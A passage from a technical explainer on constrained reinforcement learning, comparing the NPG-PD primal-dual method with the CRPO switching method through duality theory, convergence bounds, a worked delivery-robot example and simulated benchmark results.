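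All these bounds grow as γ approaches 1 and do not apply to an agent that does not discount. Lee and Ryu prove a version of the performance difference lemma for that case, replacing d* with the expected number of visits to states that the agent eventually leaves for good. They use it to prove that the natural policy gradient converges, but a softmax policy can still fail to reach the optimal value. In one of their examples, staying put for ever has a value of 0, while any positive probability of leaving gives a value of −1. A softmax policy always gives leaving some probability, so its value stays at −1 however many updates it makes. This problem does not arise with non-negative rewards.

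### What errors in the Q-values do

In practice the agent has only estimates, Q̂_t. The KL identity and the bound on log Z hold for any bounded numbers in the exponent, so that part of the argument is unaffected. The performance difference lemma, however, needs the true Q-values. Using estimates adds the following to the gap in each state:

Σ_a [π*(a|s) − π_t(a|s)] [Q_t(s,a) − Q̂_t(s,a)].

If every estimate is within ε of the truth, this term is at most 2ε, which adds at most 2ε/(1−γ) to the average gap. With ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, that is 2 on a scale of 10, and more rounds do not reduce it. An error that is the same for every action in a state cancels in the sum. Random errors that average zero also tend to cancel over many rounds, although noisier scores have a wider range and so increase the α² term. The lasting damage comes from a consistent bias towards some actions, which does not cancel.

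The agent also learns its Q-values from the states that π_t visits, while the lemma weights errors by how often π* visits each state. An agent that has never been near the best route may therefore have poor estimates where it needs good ones. Agarwal and colleagues analyze this problem for Q-values that are weighted sums of given features of the state and action. They split the error into two parts. The first comes from having too little data, and it is multiplied by a number that measures how well the data cover the features that matter for π*. More samples can remove this part. The second is the error that even the best-fitting weights would have on the states π* visits.

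Their guarantee is for the best policy found during training, and its bound shrinks only as 1/√T, apart from the error terms. The argument for a faster rate needs every update to improve the policy, and an update based on wrong Q-values may not. Agarwal and colleagues write that a faster rate seems to require stronger conditions on the errors. With an entropy bonus, *Linear Convergence of Entropy-Regularized Natural Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2021) proves a rate of about 1/T under a weak condition on how well the data cover the relevant states, and a linear rate under additional conditions. Both rates hold only up to the approximation error. Zhan and colleagues similarly find that, for regularised problems in general, the error shrinks at a linear rate until it reaches a floor set by the quality of the estimates.

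Accurate estimates can take more work than the policy updates themselves. Xu and colleagues calculate that, to keep their method's 1/√T rate with a table of Q-values, the number of temporal-difference learning steps in each round must grow roughly in proportion to T, so the total grows roughly as T². Their guarantee also includes a factor equal to the square root of the number of state-action pairs, which is about 32 for 100 states and ten actions. This factor arises because their proof bounds the change in value using the size of the whole Q-table. Bounding log Z directly, as above, avoids it.

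### What changes when the objective changes

A safe agent often changes its objective during training. It may score actions by Q_r − λ_tQ_c, with a multiplier λ_t that changes between rounds, or switch between Q_r and −Q_c. Each update still improves the policy on that round's objective, but the next round may use a different one.

The robot example shows that such improvements can mean little. Suppose the robot starts at 50/50 with α = 1, and λ alternates between 1 and 0.2.

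| Round | λ | P(fast) before and after | V_r − λV_c before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.500 → 0.401 | 0.200 → 0.239 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.401 → 0.500 | 0.561 → 0.600 |

Each of the two updates raises the weighted value by about 0.04, yet after both, the robot has the same policy it started with. Over 100 such cycles, the improvements add up to 7.9, although no reward or cost in this problem exceeds 1.

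The proof of the 1/T rate fails when λ changes between rounds. It relied on the improvements adding up to at most 1/(1−γ), which is true only if the value at the end of one round equals the value at the start of the next. When λ changes, these two values differ by the change in λ times the policy's cost. The guarantee for the last policy also fails, because neither reward nor cost has to improve from one round to the next, as Ding and colleagues point out.

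Ding and colleagues keep the improvement argument and add up these differences. The sum adds 2η_λ/(1−γ)³ to the bound on the average gap in weighted value, where η_λ is the multiplier's step size. With γ = 0, T = 1,000 and their choice of η_λ = 2(1−γ)/√T, this term is about 0.13, while the rest of the bound is 0.0015. The changing multiplier therefore accounts for almost all of the bound and slows the convergence rate to 1/√T.

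Gladin and colleagues avoid the problem by changing λ only between runs of an inner loop. The inner loop uses entropy-regularised updates, which converge at a linear rate. Ding and colleagues object that such double loops often need more computation and are harder to tune.

The square-root argument needs no improvement at all, so it survives any change of objective. The performance difference lemma holds for each round's score separately. The KL identity holds whatever the scores are, and the distances still cancel because they all refer to the same π*, which is now the best policy within the cost limit. Only the range of the scores changes. If λ never exceeds Λ, the scores span at most (1+Λ)/(1−γ), and the bound becomes

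average of [V_r(π*) − λ_tV_c(π*)] − [V_r(π_t) − λ_tV_c(π_t)] ≤ (1+Λ) √(2 log|A|/T) / (1−γ)².

This robustness comes from the proof strategy, which Agarwal and colleagues borrowed from Even-Dar and colleagues (2009), who studied MDPs whose rewards change over time and used an algorithm that amounts to the same update. The argument also covers switching between reward and cost updates, where, as Xu and colleagues note, the usual analysis with a fixed objective does not apply. They add the shortfall in reward over the reward rounds to the excess cost over the cost rounds, and use the total to bound the number of cost rounds.

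A small average gap in weighted value does not by itself mean that the agent stays within its cost limit. With α = 0.1 instead of 1, the alternating robot's average gap from the optimal 40% policy is only 0.002, but the robot goes fast between 49% and 50% of the time, so its cost stays well above the limit of 0.4. The multiplier in this example averages 0.6, the value at which the two actions tie, and does not adjust to the excess cost. Separate guarantees for reward and cost require a multiplier that rises when the cost is above the limit and falls when it is below.

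## How does a Lagrangian method learn the weight on cost?

The simplest way to combine the two Q-values is to choose a weight λ before training and apply the softmax update to Q_r − λQ_c. No choice of λ works for the delivery robot. Each update adds α(0.6 − λ) to its log-odds of going fast, so it ends up always going fast if λ is below 0.6 and always going slow if λ is above 0.6. With λ = 0.59 it still ends up always going fast, but takes longer, and with λ = 0.6 it keeps its starting policy.

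Fixed weights do better in larger problems, where the best deterministic policy is often close to the best policy overall. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) shows that varying the weight gives the same set of best trade-offs between reward and cost as varying the limit. The designer still has to find the weight that matches a given limit, and testing each candidate takes a full training run. With three constraints and ten candidate weights for each, testing every combination takes a thousand runs. Lagrangian methods instead adjust the weight λ during a single run, using the cost they observe.

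### The Lagrangian and its dual

The Lagrangian puts the reward and the constraint into one expression:

L(π, λ) = V_r − λ(V_c − b), with λ ≥ 0.

Suppose the agent picks a policy to make L large, and an opponent then picks λ to make it small. If the policy's cost exceeds the limit, the opponent can make λ ever larger and push L towards minus infinity. If the cost is within the limit, the opponent can do no better than λ = 0, which leaves L equal to V_r. The agent's best choice is therefore the solution of the constrained problem.

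Now let the opponent move first. For each λ, the agent's best reply gives the dual function D(λ), the maximum of L(π, λ) over all policies. D(λ) can never be less than the best reward within the limit, because the policy that earns that reward has V_c ≤ b, so the second term of L cannot lower its score. For the robot, the best reply is always one of the two deterministic policies, and

D(λ) = the larger of 1 − 0.6λ (always fast) and 0.4 + 0.4λ (always slow).

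This function falls from 1 at λ = 0 to a minimum of 0.64 at λ = 0.6, then rises again. The λ at the minimum is λ*. The minimum equals the reward of the best policy within the limit, so the duality gap, which is the difference between the two, is zero here.

### Why the gap is zero

Optimisation theory guarantees a zero duality gap for concave problems that meet a mild condition, but a CMDP is not concave in the policy. Ding and colleagues prove this with a small example. An agent reaches a second state with probability q and makes a costly mistake there with probability m, so V_c = qm. One policy has q = 10/11 and m = 1/11, and another swaps these values. Both have a cost of 0.083, which is within a limit of 0.1. The policy halfway between them has q = m = 1/2 and a cost of 0.25, which exceeds the limit.

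A better way to average two policies is to toss a coin before each run to choose one, then follow it throughout. The cost is then 0.083 again. An ordinary policy can do the same without the coin by reaching the second state half the time and making the mistake there with probability 0.165.

This works in general. A policy's occupancy measure is the discounted number of times the agent takes each action in each state, and V_r and V_c are both linear in it. The average of two occupancy measures is the occupancy measure of some third policy. The problem is therefore a linear program in the occupancy measure, even though it is not concave in the action probabilities, so the best achievable reward is a concave function of the limit b.

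The slope of that function is λ*. If the robot's limit rises from 0.4 to 0.5, its best reward rises from 0.64 to 0.70, a gain of 0.6 in reward per unit of cost. So λ* is the reward lost per unit of cost when the limit is tightened slightly.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues observe that, with a zero duality gap, constrained reinforcement learning seems no harder than ordinary reinforcement learning apart from finding the multipliers. But a zero gap means only that the primal and dual problems have the same optimal value. It does not determine a policy, as the robot's tie at λ = 0.6 shows.

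The gap can reopen if the agent cannot use every policy. Restricting the robot to deterministic policies lowers its best reward within the limit to 0.4, but the minimum of D stays at 0.64, so the gap is 0.24. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* proves that the gap is small if the available policies, such as those a neural network can represent, are rich enough. Uncertainty about the environment can also open a gap. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) studies agents that must prepare for the worst transition probabilities within a given range. The worst case for reward may differ from the worst case for cost, so no single occupancy measure describes both. In the paper's example, the gap is positive and vanishes when the range shrinks to a point.

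### How large the multiplier can be

A learning method needs to know roughly where to look for λ*. Slater's condition makes this possible. It requires some policy π̄ that stays below the limit with room to spare:

V_c(π̄) ≤ b − ξ, for some slack ξ > 0.

Ding and colleagues consider this mild in practice, because designers usually know at least one clearly safe policy. The bound on λ* then takes one line. The dual function is at least as large as the Lagrangian of any particular policy, including π̄, so

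V_r(π*) = D(λ*) ≥ V_r(π̄) − λ*(V_c(π̄) − b) ≥ V_r(π̄) + λ*ξ,

and therefore

λ* ≤ [V_r(π*) − V_r(π̄)] / ξ.

The numerator is the reward that the safe policy gives up, and the denominator is its slack. For the robot, "always slow" gives up 0.64 − 0.4 = 0.24 and has a slack of 0.4, so the bound is 0.6. This equals λ* because "always slow" is a best reply at λ*. If the designer knew only that the robot could stay parked, with no reward and no cost, the bound would be 0.64/0.4 = 1.6.

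The designer usually doesn't know V_r(π*) either. Since values lie between 0 and 1/(1−γ), a cruder bound is 1/((1−γ)ξ), or 2.5 for the robot.

### One round of NPG-PD

One could minimise D directly by training an agent to the optimum for one λ, adjusting λ, and training again. Each adjustment would require a complete reinforcement-learning run.

Ding, Zhang and colleagues presented the natural policy gradient primal-dual method (NPG-PD) in *Natural Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2020). In each round, it takes one step on the policy and one on the multiplier. Round t goes as follows.

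1. Estimate Q_r, Q_c and V_c for the current policy π_t.
2. Apply the softmax update with the score Q_r − λ_tQ_c. This gives π_{t+1}.
3. Move the multiplier by its step size times the excess cost: λ_t + η_λ(V_c − b).
4. If the result lies outside the interval from 0 to 2/((1−γ)ξ), replace it with the nearer end. This gives λ_{t+1}.

The paper sets α = 2 log|A|/(1−γ), and the later journal paper sets η_λ = 2(1−γ)/√T for a run of T rounds. For the robot, with T = 100, these formulas give α ≈ 1.39 and η_λ = 0.2. The robot starts with a probability of 0.5 for each of its two actions. Its multiplier λ starts at 0 and can range from 0 to 5.

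| Round | λ | P(fast), equal to V_c | Effect of this round's policy update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | faster |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.70 | faster |
| 3 | 0.08 | 0.84 | faster |
| 8 | 0.61 | 0.98 | slightly slower |
| 16 | 1.40 | 0.36 | slower |

At first the weight on cost is negligible and the robot speeds up. Its cost is above the limit, so λ grows, and once λ passes 0.6 the updates slow the robot down. As long as λ stays inside its interval, it equals η_λ times the total excess cost so far. By round 16 the total has reached 7.0, which gives λ = 0.2 × 7.0 = 1.40.

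At that point λ is well above 0.6 although the cost is already below the limit, so the robot keeps slowing down. It eventually swings between almost never going fast and going fast 98% of the time. Over the 100 rounds, however, its average cost is 0.42 and its average reward is 0.65, close to the optimal policy's 0.40 and 0.64.

### What the theorem guarantees

The theorem covers these averages. For a policy with a separate parameter for each state and action, and with exact Q-values, Ding and colleagues prove that the average reward gap and the average excess cost both shrink at a rate of 1/√T. With the step sizes above, the terms in their proof add up to at most

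- 6.5/((1−γ)²√T) for the average reward gap, and
- (1/ξ + 6.5ξ)/((1−γ)²√T) for the average excess cost.

The number of states appears in neither bound, and the number of actions appears only in the policy's step size. The 2020 paper used a multiplier step half as large, which reduces the 6.5 in the reward bound to 4.

The bounds are very loose for the robot. After 100 rounds they allow a reward gap of 0.65 and an excess cost of 0.51, while the actual excess cost is 0.02 and there is no reward gap. Long horizons make them much looser. With γ = 0.9, guaranteeing an average reward gap of 0.1 takes about 42 million rounds, compared with 2,000 for an agent with no constraint.

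An agent can achieve the average performance of the T policies by drawing one at random before each run and following it throughout. The last policy is not guaranteed to achieve this average. In *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs*, Ding, Wei and colleagues link oscillating policies to broken constraints and sensitivity to settings such as step sizes.

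Ding and colleagues also analyse a version that takes ordinary gradient steps on the action probabilities and projects the result back onto valid distributions. Their bounds for this version shrink only as 1/T^(1/4), so halving them takes sixteen times as many rounds instead of four. The bounds also grow with the number of states and actions, and the starting policy must earn at least as much reward as π*. Ding and colleagues call this result restrictive and leave a better one to future work, so its limits may come more from the available proof than from the method.

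### How the proof combines two kinds of regret

The proof treats the policy and the multiplier as two learners, each with its own regret. Let g_t = V_r(π*) − V_r(π_t) be the reward gap in round t and e_t = V_c(π_t) − b be the excess cost.

The policy's regret comes from adding up softmax updates while the objective changes. Since π* costs at most b, bounding its weighted advantage over π_t also bounds g_t + λ_te_t:

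average of (g_t + λ_te_t) ≤ R_π.

With a cap of Λ = 2/((1−γ)ξ) on the multiplier, the general square-root argument would give R_π ≈ 0.22 for the robot after 1,000 rounds. Ding and colleagues get 0.13 by using the fact that λ changes slowly. The advantage is much bigger for γ = 0.9 and ξ = 0.4, where the two figures are about 190 and 13. Neither is informative when values lie between 0 and 10, but using the slow change in λ reduces the figure by a factor of order 1/((1−γ)ξ), which would otherwise require more rounds.

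The multiplier is also a learner, and its payoff in round t is λ_te_t. Compare it with some fixed λ in the interval. One step changes the squared distance between them as follows:

(λ_{t+1} − λ)² ≤ (λ_t − λ)² + 2η_λe_t(λ_t − λ) + η_λ²e_t².

Clipping can only bring λ_{t+1} closer to λ, which explains the inequality. Adding up the rounds cancels the intermediate distances, just as the KL distances cancelled in the policy's proof. Since |e_t| ≤ 1/(1−γ) and the multiplier starts at zero, the result is

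average of (λ − λ_t)e_t ≤ λ²/(2η_λT) + η_λ/(2(1−γ)²).

Now add the two inequalities. The changing multiplier λ_t drops out, leaving

average g_t + λ × (average e_t) ≤ R_π + λ²/(2η_λT) + η_λ/(2(1−γ)²).

This holds for every fixed λ in the interval, so setting λ = 0 gives the bound on the reward gap.

For the excess cost, we choose the top of the interval, C = 2/((1−γ)ξ). There is one complication, because the average reward gap may be negative. A policy that breaks the limit can earn more than π*, and this extra reward could hide the violation. But λ* limits how much there is to earn. An average excess of e can bring at most λ*e of extra reward, because the best reward is a concave function of the limit and has slope λ* at b. (Some single policy has exactly the average reward and cost, so the argument applies to averages too.) If B is the right-hand side at λ = C, we get

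(C − λ*) × (average excess) ≤ B.

Since C is at least twice λ*, the average excess is at most 2B/C. This is why the interval extends to twice the crude bound on λ*. If it ended at λ*, C − λ* would be zero and the inequality would not limit the violation.

Ding and colleagues also show how to remove the remaining average violation. The agent trains with a slightly lower limit, b − δ. If δ is of the same order as the target accuracy, the average cost falls within the original limit after enough rounds. For the robot, training with a limit of 0.35 would reduce the best reward from 0.64 to 0.61.

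### Policies without a separate number for every state

A neural network cannot set the action probabilities in each state independently, so the duality gap may not be zero. Ding and colleagues handle this by comparing the agent with the best policy of any kind, including policies the network cannot represent. The network's limited ability to represent policies then appears as an error term.

The 2025 journal version by Ding and colleagues covers log-linear policies, which apply the softmax function to weighted sums of given features, and general smooth policies, which include many neural networks. For both, the average reward gap and the average excess cost shrink as 1/√T until they reach a floor. In the 2020 paper, the bound on excess cost for general policies shrank more slowly, as 1/T^(1/4).

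The floor has the same two parts as in learning without constraints, one from limited data and one from the error that remains even with the best-fitting weights. The reward bound for general smooth policies multiplies the square root of each part by (1 + 2/ξ)/(1−γ)², which is 600 when γ = 0.9 and ξ = 0.4. A mean squared error of 0.0001 on the states π* visits would therefore allow a reward gap of 6 on a scale of 10. The result shows that approximation errors do not grow without limit over training, but it does not guarantee good performance at realistic error levels.

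### Learning from samples

In the sample-based version, the agent estimates everything from runs in the environment. After each step, it ends the run with probability 1−γ. The chance that the run continues past k steps is then γ^k, so the plain sum of rewards equals the discounted value on average. With γ = 0.9, a run lasts ten steps on average.

In each round, the agent uses K such samples to fit two update directions, one for reward and one for cost, and combines them using the current λ. It estimates V_c from a separate run. The sampling error shrinks as 1/√K, and the error from running only T rounds shrinks as 1/√T, so reaching an accuracy of ε takes about 1/ε² samples in each of about 1/ε² rounds. The total is on the order of 1/ε⁴ samples, so halving the error takes sixteen times as much data. The authors' previous analysis gave a total on the order of 1/ε⁸.

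The improvement depends on the smallest eigenvalue of the Fisher information matrix not being close to zero. Ding and colleagues note that this condition can fail for a softmax policy with a separate parameter for every state and action, the case in which the rest of their theory is strongest. Under weaker assumptions, the sampling error shrinks only as 1/K^(1/4), which would raise the total to about 1/ε⁶.

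A later algorithm adds an entropy bonus and a quadratic penalty to the primal-dual scheme. According to *Last-Iterate Convergence of General Parameterized Policies in Constrained MDPs*, it needs at most about 1/ε⁴ samples, ignoring logarithmic factors, and its guarantee applies to the final policy.

### How it performed on simulated robots

Ding and colleagues tested the sample-based method on six robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo. Each robot earned reward for walking and had a cost limit of 25 on its speed. They compared NPG-PD with four other methods. TRPO-Lagrangian and PPO-Lagrangian add a multiplier to popular deep-learning algorithms, while CUP and FOCOPS use more recent techniques for constrained policy updates.

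| Robot | Result for NPG-PD |
|---|---|
| Ant, Humanoid | Higher reward than all four, at similar cost |
| HalfCheetah | Also ahead of the other methods |
| Walker2d | About level with PPO-Lagrangian, ahead of the other three |
| Hopper | Slowed by early oscillation, then higher reward than CUP and FOCOPS |
| Swimmer | Competitive with CUP and FOCOPS |

These results are encouraging, but each curve averages only three training runs. The confidence intervals come from 1,000 bootstrap samples of those runs, so they cannot reflect variation that the three runs missed. All six tasks also use the same kind of constraint, a speed limit. Because the limit conflicts directly with the reward for walking, the agent gets frequent information about the trade-off, which it would not get from a cost that arises only in rare accidents.

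## Can the agent switch between reward and cost instead of learning a weight?

A Lagrangian agent reacts slowly to a broken limit because its multiplier takes several rounds to rise and to fall again. Constraint-rectified policy optimization (CRPO), a method by Xu and colleagues, uses no multiplier. In every round, it checks the estimated cost and then takes a step on reward alone or on cost alone. It is a primal method because it updates only the policy.

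### One round of CRPO

Besides the cost limit b, the designer sets a small tolerance κ. Round t goes as follows.

1. Estimate Q_r and Q_c for the current policy π_t, and average Q_c to estimate V_c.
2. If the estimate of V_c is at most b + κ, store π_t and apply the softmax update with the score Q_r.
3. If it is higher, apply the softmax update with the score −Q_c and store nothing.

After T rounds, the algorithm draws one of the stored policies at random, each with the same probability, and returns it.

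With several costs, the agent picks any one that exceeds its limit plus the tolerance and takes a step to lower it. The agent can start from a policy that breaks the limits. Other policy optimisers can replace the softmax update, including trust region policy optimization (TRPO), which caps the KL divergence of each step, so a designer who already has a program for ordinary reinforcement learning has little to add.

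The idea comes from a 2016 method by Lan and Zhou for convex problems with a single constraint. Xu and colleagues extended it to several constraints and to a problem that is not concave in the policy. Ding and colleagues also describe this kind of switching, but their printed formula reverses the two cases, so an agent that followed it would pursue reward when it was breaking the limit and safety when it was not.

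### The weight hidden in the switching

Suppose the robot starts with a 50% chance of going fast, and α = 0.2 and κ = 0.02, so it takes a reward step whenever its cost is at most 0.42. A reward step adds 0.12 to its log-odds of going fast, and a cost step subtracts 0.2.

| Round | P(fast), equal to V_c | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | cost |
| 2 | 0.450 | cost |
| 3 | 0.401 | reward |
| 4 | 0.430 | cost |
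| 5 | 0.382 | reward |
| 6 | 0.411 | reward |
| 7 | 0.440 | cost |
| 8 | 0.392 | reward |
| 9 | 0.421 | cost |
| 10 | 0.373 | reward |

In round 11 the robot is back at 0.401, and rounds 3 to 10 repeat from then on. The five policies the algorithm stores in each cycle have an average cost of 0.392 and an average reward of 0.635, close to the optimal policy's 0.4 and 0.64.

Each cycle has three cost steps and five reward steps, a ratio of 0.6, which is exactly λ*. This ratio doesn't depend on the step size α. A reward step adds 0.6α to the log-odds and a cost step subtracts α. Because the log-odds stay close to the switching point, the additions and subtractions must cancel in the long run, which requires 0.6 cost steps for every reward step.

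We can also see the weight in the formula for the policy. The robot's Q-values never change, so after N_r reward steps and N_c cost steps its policy is the starting policy times

exp( αN_r [ Q_r − (N_c/N_r) Q_c ] ),

renormalised. The ratio N_c/N_r sits where a Lagrangian method would have λ. Switching thus reproduces the multiplier as a frequency.

This calculation is an illustration, and Xu and colleagues do not prove this result. In longer tasks the Q-values change with the policy, so two cost steps can have quite different effects, and the counts may not match λ* this closely.

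### Why cost steps cannot use up all the rounds

An agent that switches objectives could conceivably spend the whole run on cost steps, or its reward steps and cost steps could undo each other's gains. The proof rules out both problems by measuring both kinds of step against the same target, the best policy π* within the cost limit.

Let D_t be KL(π*‖π_t), averaged over the states that π* visits. The tools from the reward-only proof (the KL identity, the bound on log Z and the performance difference lemma) work for the score −Q_c just as they do for Q_r. With exact Q-values, a cost step satisfies

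D_t − D_{t+1} ≥ α(1−γ) [V_c(π_t) − V_c(π*)] − α²/(2(1−γ)²).

The agent takes a cost step only if V_c(π_t) is above b + κ, while V_c(π*) is at most b. The bracket is therefore larger than κ. Every cost step brings the policy closer to π* by at least α(1−γ)κ, apart from the small last term. (The step size of Xu and colleagues already includes the factor 1−γ, so in their notation the drop is simply the step size times the tolerance.)

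In the robot's first round, the distance falls from 0.0201 to 0.0051. The drop of 0.0150 is the step size times the difference in cost (0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02), minus a correction of 0.005 for the size of the step. The tolerance must be large enough to outweigh that correction. The tolerance in the table is slightly too small, and the cost step in round 9 takes the robot from 0.421 to 0.373, slightly farther from 0.4.

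A reward step satisfies the same inequality with the reward gap g_t = V_r(π*) − V_r(π_t) in the bracket. When we add up all T rounds, the intermediate distances cancel and leave

α(1−γ) [ sum of g_t over reward rounds + κN_c ] ≤ D_1 + α²T/(2(1−γ)²).

The initial distance D_1 is finite (at most log|A| from a uniform start). We choose κ so that the right-hand side is at most half of α(1−γ)κT. If every round were a cost round, the left-hand side would be α(1−γ)κT, which would violate the inequality. So the agent takes at least one reward step, and the store is not empty.

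If the reward gaps sum to zero or less, the stored policies earn at least as much reward as π* on average, which is possible because the tolerance lets them exceed the cost limit slightly. If the sum is positive, κN_c alone must be below the bound, so fewer than half of the rounds are cost rounds. More than T/2 policies are therefore stored, and since their gaps total at most κT/2, their average gap is below κ.

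With the best step size, this argument needs a tolerance of

κ = 2√(2 log|A|/T) / (1−γ)²,

which is twice the guaranteed gap of an agent that only maximises reward. For the robot and 1,000 rounds, that is 0.074.

### What the theorem guarantees

Xu and colleagues prove their theorem for Q-values that the agent estimates by temporal-difference learning. A bad estimate could send the algorithm into the wrong branch. They therefore show first that, with probability at least 1−δ, the estimates are accurate enough throughout the run, and carry out the rest of the argument for such runs. For a policy with a separate parameter for each state and action, the expected reward gap and the expected excess cost of the randomly drawn policy are then both at most of order

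√(|S||A|) / ((1−γ)^1.5 √T),

where |S| is the number of states.

CRPO's guarantee on cost is stronger than its guarantee on reward. Every stored policy has passed the check, so whichever one is drawn has a cost of at most b + κ plus the estimation error. Its reward is near-optimal only on average over the draw, and a policy from an early round may be poor. NPG-PD's theorem guarantees less about cost because it bounds the average excess cost, so rounds below the limit can offset rounds above it. CRPO's proof also does not use Slater's condition, so its bound does not grow when even the safest policy has little slack.

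The theorem's constants are so large that a designer has to choose the tolerance by other means. With 100 states, ten actions, γ = 0.9, rewards and costs between 0 and 1, and a starting distance of log 10, the theorem prescribes a tolerance of about 18,600/√T. This stays above 10 until T reaches about 3.5 million. No policy can have a discounted cost above 10, so in any shorter run an agent with this tolerance would never take a cost step.

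### How it did on Cartpole and Acrobot

Xu and colleagues tested CRPO on two standard control tasks, each with two constraints. In Cartpole, the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright and earns a reward of 1 for every step, up to 200 steps. One cost counts the steps the cart spends in five forbidden strips of the track, and the other counts the steps when the pole leans more than 6 degrees. In Acrobot, the agent swings up a pendulum with two links and earns reward when its tip is at a target height. One cost penalises applying a certain torque while the first link swings anticlockwise, and the other penalises applying it while the second link swings anticlockwise relative to the first.

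The comparison was between CRPO, with a tolerance of 0.5, and a primal-dual method whose multiplier started at zero. Both methods used TRPO for their policy steps, and the policy was a neural network with two hidden layers of 128 units. Over ten random seeds, CRPO's costs fell below the limits much sooner and then followed them almost exactly. The primal-dual method also met the limits eventually, but it tended to overshoot or undershoot them and earned less reward than CRPO. TRPO without constraints earned the most reward but broke the limits.

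The tests also support the claim that CRPO is easier to tune than the baseline. Of the several step sizes tried for the baseline's multiplier, the best was 0.005 on Cartpole but 0.0005 on Acrobot. With too small a step, the multiplier enforced the limit too slowly, and with too large a step, the agent became overcautious and earned little reward. CRPO's learning curves on Acrobot were almost the same for tolerances of 0.5, 1, 2, 5 and 10. However, an Acrobot episode lasts 500 steps and each cost can be as high as 1 per step, so even a tolerance of 10 is only 2% of the possible range.

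Two small tasks and a single baseline are weak evidence for a general advantage. The baseline's multiplier also starts at zero, so it gives the cost no weight at first, which probably explains part of its late start. Later work does confirm that slow multipliers cause problems, with *CSPO* (2026) attributing oscillations near the limit to delayed multiplier updates. Dropping the multiplier is only one way to deal with this delay, since *CSPO* keeps it and instead scales the correction for excess cost by the norm of the cost gradient, which measures how strongly the cost responds to a change in the policy. In navigation and locomotion tasks, this made recovery from violations more stable than with strong baselines.

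### Is CRPO's guarantee really faster?

Xu and colleagues also claimed that CRPO has a theoretical advantage over NPG-PD when policies use neural networks. They proved that CRPO's excess cost shrinks as 1/√T over T rounds, whereas the 2020 analysis by Ding and colleagues gave NPG-PD a rate of 1/T^(1/4). At these rates, reducing the bound to a tenth takes 100 times as many rounds with CRPO and 10,000 times as many with NPG-PD.

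This advantage no longer holds, because the later analysis by Ding and colleagues gives NPG-PD the same 1/√T rate, down to an error floor. The algorithm hardly changed. The 2020 version for general policies let the multiplier grow without limit, and the later version caps it. The rest of the improvement comes from a better proof, which replaces a standard argument from online optimisation with one based on regret. For policies with a separate parameter for each state and action, the two methods never differed in this respect, and *Policy Optimization for Constrained MDPs* (2021) already described their rates as of the same order.

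Xu and colleagues took the quick fall in cost on Cartpole and Acrobot as confirmation of the better rate. Now that the rates are equal, the immediate switch to cost steps is a more likely explanation.

Bai, Bedi and Aggarwal (2022), in *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, report a higher sample complexity for CRPO than for NPG-PD for both types of policy. Sample complexity here is the amount of data needed to bring both the reward gap and the excess cost down to ε. The table compares their figures with those from the methods' own analyses, leaving out constants.

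| Type of policy | Origin of the figures | NPG-PD | CRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate parameters | Bai and colleagues | 1/((1−γ)⁵ε²) | 1/((1−γ)⁷ε⁴) |
| Separate parameters | Each method's own analysis | 1/ε⁴ | 1/ε⁴ |
| General or neural | Bai and colleagues | 1/((1−γ)⁸ε⁶) | 1/((1−γ)¹³ε⁶) |
| General | Later analysis by Ding and colleagues | 1/ε⁴ | – |

The large difference in the first row seems to come from counting rounds for NPG-PD and samples for CRPO. In the analysis by Ding and colleagues, NPG-PD needs 1/ε² rounds. CRPO also needs about 1/ε² rounds, each with roughly 1/ε² steps of temporal-difference learning, so the two methods depend on ε in the same way when both are counted in rounds. Their sample counts are not directly comparable, because a sample is a whole run through the environment for NPG-PD and a single step for CRPO.

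For neural policies, CRPO's figure assumes an extremely wide network. Its theorem covers two-layer networks, and the approximation error shrinks only as m^(−1/8), where m is the network's width, so halving the error takes a network 256 times as wide. To make the error shrink as fast as 1/√T, Bai and colleagues set m to T⁴, which means a trillion hidden units for 1,000 rounds. As printed, the theorem's tolerance also contains a term proportional to m/√T, which the stated bound on excess cost leaves out. That term would be enormous at this width, so it is doubtful whether the bound holds.

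NPG-PD now has the better figure for general policies, but the assumptions differ here too. Xu and colleagues assume that a network of infinite width could represent the true Q-values, so their error vanishes as the network grows. Ding and colleagues don't assume this, and some error always remains in their result.

### What the agent loses by taking turns

The robot's cycle between 0.373 and 0.440 is an example of chattering, where the policy keeps crossing the limit instead of settling. Small steps keep the cycle narrow but slow down learning. With the step size of 1.39 from the NPG-PD run and the same tolerance of 0.02, the robot cycles between 16% and 57%. This is much narrower than NPG-PD's swing from almost never going fast to 98%, which favors immediate switching.

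However, the stored policies have a lower average reward, 0.55 with a cost of 0.26, compared with 0.65 and a cost of 0.42 over NPG-PD's 100 rounds. CRPO stores only policies that pass the check, and after a large cost step their cost can be far below the limit. The policy drawn at the end then leaves much of the cost allowance unused.

A cost step also ignores the agent's reward Q-values. Suppose the robot can also park, with no reward and no cost. Parking and going slow have the same cost, so a cost step multiplies both probabilities by the same factor, even though going slow earns more reward. Only reward steps make going slow more likely relative to parking, and in the long run they make up five rounds in eight. A Lagrangian agent with the same step size makes this shift in every round. *SHAPO* (2026), which uses CRPO as one of its base algorithms, points out that CRPO follows a single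 gradient in each step, while constrained policy optimization (CPO), an older method, uses the gradients of both reward and cost.

The hard switch makes the agent sensitive to estimation errors near the threshold. In round 9 of the robot's run, the cost is 0.421 and the threshold is 0.42. If the agent underestimates its cost by 0.002, it takes a reward step instead of a cost step, and its log-odds rise by 0.12 instead of falling by 0.2. In NPG-PD with a multiplier step size of 0.2, the same error would change λ by 0.0004.

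## What does blending both Q-values near the limit change?

Under CRPO, the delivery robot's cost keeps crossing the limit because every round is a full step on either reward or cost. *Balance Reward and Safety Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Sel and colleagues, 2024) presents PCRPO, which makes this switch less abrupt by optimising reward and cost together when the cost is within a band around the limit. *Enhancing Efficiency of Safe Reinforcement Learning via Sample Manipulation* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2024) uses the same band in Efficient Safe Policy Optimization (ESPO), which also varies how much data the agent collects in each round.

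Both are primal methods, so neither uses a Lagrange multiplier. But blending the two Q-values inside the band still requires weights, and these matter about as much as λ does in a Lagrangian method.

### Three modes instead of two

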